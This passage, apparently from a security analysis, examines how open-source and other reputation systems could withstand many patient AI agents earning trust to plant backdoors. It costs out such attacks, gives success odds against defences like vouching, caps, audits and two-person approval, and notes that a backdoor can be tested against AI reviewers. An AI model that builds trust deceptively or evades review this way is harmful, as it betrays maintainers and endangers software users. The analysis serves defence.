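Resistance to fake accounts is still useful because it stops someone from using one account's good record to get thousands of others admitted. If each vouch admits only one account, someone with 200 agents has to pay for 200 agents' worth of honest work, or about $1.8 million by the earlier estimate.

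Another approach is to learn from the results of trusting people. Christiano, in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, designed a protocol for decisions such as which films or restaurants to try. Every group of honest users does nearly as well as if it had known the best choices in advance, even when the groups' tastes conflict. But the guarantee only covers the total over many decisions, so it suits restaurants much better than software releases, where one bad choice can outweigh years of good ones.

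### Vouching lists

In February 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, released a tool that lets projects require a vouch for every newcomer. Existing collaborators add a person's name to a public text file, or "denounce" someone to shut them out (mitchellh, 2026, *Vouch*). The software can then automatically close pull requests from anyone who isn't on the list. Hashimoto lets each project decide whom to vouch for, writing in his announcement, "I'm not the value police for the world" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *7th February 2026*).

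Vouch has one of the properties that Levien wanted. By default, only collaborators can vouch for others, so a newcomer who gets onto the list can't immediately add a hundred friends. Vouch also suits its main purpose of reducing the number of poor AI-written contributions. But honest newcomers must get someone's attention before they can show what they can do, and many people used to get that attention by sending a patch.

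A patient agent could easily get vouched for, since a few helpful comments might be enough. Projects can also accept each other's lists, which saves good contributors from starting again everywhere but also spreads mistakes. If 20 projects share their lists and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly vouching for a particular agent, the chance that at least one does so, and the agent gets into all 20, is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent.

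rosslazer, in *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, describes a further step. The index gathers lists from across GitHub and gives each user a single score, in which vouches from projects with many stars count for more. Its creator planned to let projects approve contributors automatically on this basis. That would turn many local judgements back into something close to the universal score that Cheng and Friedman showed to be vulnerable, and stars are a poor starting point because people can fake them.

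The programmer coderanger (2026) made a similar objection to webs of trust in general. An attacker only needs to find one trusted person who is bad at vetting new friends, which might add a year to the attack. coderanger warned that next time a language model would do that year of work instead of a human.

### Limits on who may open pull requests

GitHub's own measures mostly control the volume of contributions. In February 2026, GitHub (2026) began letting projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators. On 17 June, GitHub (2026) added a cap on how many pull requests someone without write access can have open in a project at once, with a list of exempt contributors. Later that month, GitHub (2026) let projects restrict who can open issues, the reports in which people describe bugs or request features.

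GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains why limits are needed. Developers merged about 25 million pull requests across the site in January 2023 and now merge more than 90 million a month, while a person still takes about as long to review one. An AI agent's pull requests count towards its user's limit.

Some projects have gone further. InfoQ's *AI "Vibe Coding" Threatens Open Source as Maintainers Face Crisis* (2026) reports that the drawing tool tldraw now automatically closes all outside pull requests and that Ghostty banned AI-generated code. Gooding (2026), in *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration*, reports that Rust, Godot and curl are also tightening their rules. ESLint argued in *A year of paying contributors* (2020) that it could keep going only by paying people for their time. It has now ended a contributor pool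 that paid out more than $51,000 over five years, because AI-generated pull requests made it harder to reserve the money for human work.

The cap barely restricts honest newcomers, since few of them need five changes open at once. The February settings are stricter, and Digital Today reports criticism that they effectively block outside contributions.

A cap of three open pull requests would not have slowed Jia Tan much. Even with a five-day wait for each review, a contributor could get through about four a week, which was Jia Tan's average. GitHub is also considering controls on people who send changes to hundreds of projects at once. Those might have caught Kai Gritun, but not an agent that contributed to only one project.

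GitHub's next plan could even help a patient agent. It would let projects automatically lift the cap for people with an older account or a previously merged pull request. Both are reasonable signs that someone isn't a spammer, but an agent that is building trust would soon have them.

Closing a project to outside code is more effective, because nobody can then earn merge rights by sending patches. Steve Ruiz, tldraw's founder, suggested to LeadDev that outsiders could describe problems while maintainers used AI tools to fix them. But a closed project has difficulty finding new maintainers. According to the same article, even the largest projects struggled to move contributors into senior reviewing roles before AI tools arrived. A project that never replaces its tired maintainers is vulnerable in the way XZ was.

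### Proof of personhood and legal identity

A personhood credential would let someone prove to a website that they are a real person with only one account there, without revealing who they are. It is a modern version of Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifier. A person running 200 agents as separate contributors would need 200 people's credentials.

A credential can show that a person holds an account, but not that the person does the work. People could lend their credentials to an agent's controller, much as some Americans have allegedly helped North Korean programmers pass as local workers. Borrowing 200 credentials at $500 each would add only about 6 per cent to the operation's $1.8 million cost.

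The controller's bigger problem would be the risk of exposure, because every lender might talk. In the earlier example of linked personas, the controller did best with about 40 agents and had a 15 per cent chance of success. If lenders doubled each agent's chance of discovery to 4 per cent, the best number of agents would fall to about 22 and the chance of success to 8 per cent. Personhood checks are therefore more useful against many agents than against one.

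Checking legal identities is a stronger deterrent, but it excludes more honest people, including those who lack accepted documents or have good reasons to use a pseudonym. Neither measure would stop an honest maintainer from later taking a bribe.

### Stakes and separate records

Stakes deter people who want the money back, but in the payoff model, a stake large enough to deter a software maintainer would also drive honest volunteers away. In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose more flexible stakes for marketplaces where AI agents do software work. An agent with little relevant evidence behind it would have to post more collateral or start with less risky jobs. Chishti and colleagues haven't tested this and list the treatment of newcomers as an open problem.

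They also want to keep a separate record for each type of work and give more weight to results that experts have checked. In their example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92 per cent success rate. Another has completed only 50, but has also done 30 security audits with an 85 per cent success rate under expert review. For an audit of a system holding $10 million, a simple score might rank the first agent higher, but separate records would rank the second higher.

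This would stop an agent from using easy jobs to qualify for dangerous ones, like the seller who builds a rating on postcards and then sells cameras. But a patient agent could still do 30 good audits, which would count as evidence of its competence. The proposal would then give a highly reputable agent more access to data and tools, so it could gain more from a betrayal.

### Probation and fading records

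Probation limits a newly promoted contributor's powers for a fixed period, which gives colleagues time to notice carelessness or a bad temper. But waiting for permission throughout a six-month probation is a burden for an honest volunteer and hardly affects an agent.

Institutions can also give contributions less weight as they age. With a half-life of six months, a patch counts for half as much after six months and a quarter as much after a year. An account that has been inactive for three years keeps 1.6 per cent of its score, which makes old accounts much less attractive to buy or steal.

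Letting reputation fade over time does little against an agent that keeps working. If scores halve every six months without new work, an agent that submitted patches steadily for 28 months would have 96 per cent of the highest score its pace could produce. An honest contributor who took six months off to care for a baby would lose half of theirs. At XZ, a fading record would have hurt Collin, who had slowed down because of his health, and helped Jia Tan. It would make more sense to let unused permissions expire and return them to known people on request.

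### Random audits

A project could instead thoroughly review a random sample of changes from trusted members. This hardly burdens newcomers, whose work usually gets reviewed anyway.

Audits work best against attacks spread over many contributions. If a project audited one commit in ten at random, the chance of choosing at least one of Jia Tan's eight malicious commits would be 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 per cent. If the auditor recognised a malicious commit only half the time, the chance of catching at least one would be 34 per cent. The same auditor would have a 5 per cent chance of catching an attack that needed just one commit.

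Projects can improve these odds by checking riskier changes more often. Checking every change to how a project builds its releases, and very few corrections to its manual, would take less time than checking a tenth of all changes. Audits also have to happen before release, because finding a backdoor a month later doesn't remove an intruder who has already used it.

### Making a good record buy less

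Toomore Chiang argued in November 2026 that tighter limits on outsiders don't address the problem, because the XZ and Shai-Hulud releases came from trusted accounts. Shai-Hulud is a worm, a program that spreads itself by stealing a developer's publishing credentials and adding itself to every package they give access to. It then does the same to developers who install those packages.

The attacks continued through 2026. *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026) describes how one compromised account led to malicious code in hundreds of packages, and *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) describes several later waves. *Shai-Hulud hackers* (Cluley) reports that Australian police charged two men in August over their alleged part in the group blamed for the worm. In a separate attack reported in October, a hacker used a developer's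 account to replace a program's official release files (Kovacs, 2026, *Hijacked Developer Account Used to Plant Stealer in OVHcloud CLI*). Researchers traced the break-in to March.

Chiang is right that restrictions on newcomers would not have stopped these releases. But the restrictions are mainly meant to save maintainers' time, and exhaustion was part of why Collin was ready to share control. A maintainer who has fewer bad pull requests to read may feel less pressure to promote the first helpful stranger.

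A project can defend against attackers who earn trusted status, like Jia Tan, or steal it, like Shai-Hulud's operators, by reducing what any trusted account can do alone. In August, developers of GRASS, a mapping program, discussed GitHub's cap on open pull requests per user. In that discussion, *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, Choinière (2026) wanted protection that would still work if someone hijacked a close collaborator's account.

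One defence is to require two people to approve every release. The controller in the earlier example, who had an 87 per cent chance of success with 200 independent agents, would have to place them in pairs. With 100 pairs, the chance that both agents in at least one pair succeed is about 1 per cent.

That calculation assumes that the first agent can't help the second. If a promoted agent could get its partner promoted half the time, the controller's chance would rise to 63 per cent. A project therefore needs people other than its newest members to decide on promotions. The rule also works only if the second person looks at the release, and it can't help a project with only one maintainer.

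Reproducible builds let anyone turn a project's public source code into a release and check that it matches the official one exactly. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* names the handover of control as the root cause of the XZ attack and releases that outsiders couldn't reproduce as a contributing factor. Comparing Jia Tan's packages with the public code could have revealed that they differed. An attacker could respond by putting all the malicious code in the public source, but more people could then see it. Setting up reproducible builds can take a lot of work, but the check is easy to repeat afterwards.

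Narrow permissions limit the damage from any single account. A worm that steals a credential for one package can't use it to publish any other. Narrow permissions do less for a small project with a single package, because the right to publish that package is the one that matters.

The most thorough change would be to review trusted members' work as carefully as a stranger's. Maintainers could still use reputation to decide what to read first, but they would read everything. Of these measures, only this one would directly affect a trusted contributor's ordinary patches, and it takes the most time.

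### Whether AI can do the extra reviewing

Suppose a project receives 100 changes a week, 30 from newcomers and 70 from trusted members. If reviewers spend half an hour on each newcomer's change and five minutes on each trusted member's, they need about 21 hours a week. Spending half an hour on every change would take 50 hours. At $75 an hour, the additional 29 or so hours a week would cost about $114,000 a year.

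Many projects can't pay that. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) summarises an article that six authors wrote for the Association for Computing Machinery's Technology Policy Council. They note that the Apache Software Foundation, which relies on volunteers and sponsors, took in about $2.4 million in 2024, less than 1 per cent of the Linux Foundation's income. They also argue that people still have to judge what AI produces.

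AI review would be much cheaper. At $2 per change, reviewing all 100 would cost about $10,400 a year, although the strongest models could cost several times more. Some maintainers already use AI review. One OpenClaw maintainer told GitHub that they use its Copilot tool whenever they review an AI-written pull request.

There is good evidence that AI can find flaws other methods miss. *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop* reports that Joshua Rogers, working with an AI tool called ZeroPath, found more than 100 real bugs in curl that earlier automated tools had missed. However, nobody had deliberately hidden those bugs. A backdoor's author may test it against the same AI models that reviewers use, so those models could be less likely to detect it.

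False alarms also matter. If a project gets 100 changes a week and an AI reviewer wrongly flags 2 per cent of them, maintainers spend about an hour a week checking those two changes. If it wrongly flags 20 per cent, they need ten hours a week and will probably start ignoring the reviewer.

One advantage of an AI reviewer over a colleague is that a project can give it a change without the sender's name or history, so it has no reason to be lenient with a trusted contributor. This would matter if coding agents become easier to deceive after receiving good help, as they did in *The Long Con on the Web*. Using models from different companies should also reduce the chance that every reviewer misses the same flaw.

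AI can therefore probably handle a first review of every change, whoever sends it. Letting AI alone approve releases or promotions would be unwise, because these are far rarer and a mistake does much more harm. If a project publishes one release a month and a second person spends four hours checking it, the checks take 48 hours a year. Even a small project could find that time if it had a second person, and companies that depend on the software could pay for one.

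### Ranking the four institutions

The table ranks the four institutions by how well they would withstand many patient agents, strongest first. The open-source row describes a small project where one person can publish a release.

| Institution | Cost of an identity | Cost of a record | What the record buys unchecked | Reversibility | Likely time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wikipedia | none | 30 days and 500 edits for early rights; perhaps two years for administrator | deleting pages, blocking users, publishing articles without the usual review | high for edits; low once others repeat false text | minutes for misused tools; up to years for false text |
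| 2. Marketplaces | low on a blockchain; higher where the platform checks identity | weeks or months of sales or jobs | faster payment, larger orders, sometimes access to clients' systems | high for money still in escrow; low for stolen data | days or weeks for missing goods; months or more for copied data |
| 3. Peer review | low, unless organisers check publications | months for a first invitation; years to become an editor | a confidential opinion; for editors, the choice of reviewers | moderate; journals can retract papers, but slowly | years, if ever |
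| 4. Open source | none | weeks to more than two years | a release that runs on users' computers | low once an intruder has used it | weeks or months, often by luck |

How well a reputation system holds up against many patient agents depends mainly on how much harm a trusted account can do before anyone notices, and how much of that harm others can undo. Free registration doesn't explain the ranking, since Wikipedia and open source both allow it and are at opposite ends. The effort needed to build a record doesn't explain it either, because agents reduce that effort in every system.

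Wikipedia ranks first because other administrators can see and reverse nearly everything that one administrator does. Its weakness is false text in articles that few people read, but an attacker hardly needs a reputation to write that. Marketplaces are a close second because customers soon notice when goods don't arrive, and a platform that still holds their money can return it. Freelance jobs that give access to a company's systems are much riskier and would rank near the bottom of the table if listed separately.

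Peer review is harder to rank. It could arguably go last, because a biased reviewer might never be caught, whereas a user exposed the XZ backdoor in five weeks. But each reviewer usually gives one of three or four opinions on a paper, so a single betrayal does little harm. A group of agents assigned to the same paper, or one agent that became an editor, would be much more dangerous.

Small open-source projects come last because one trusted person can send harmful code to many computers, and withdrawing the release doesn't undo a break-in. Luck also played a large part in exposing the XZ backdoor. A project that required two independent people to approve each release, and let outsiders reproduce it, would rank well above peer review even if it didn't change how it judges newcomers.
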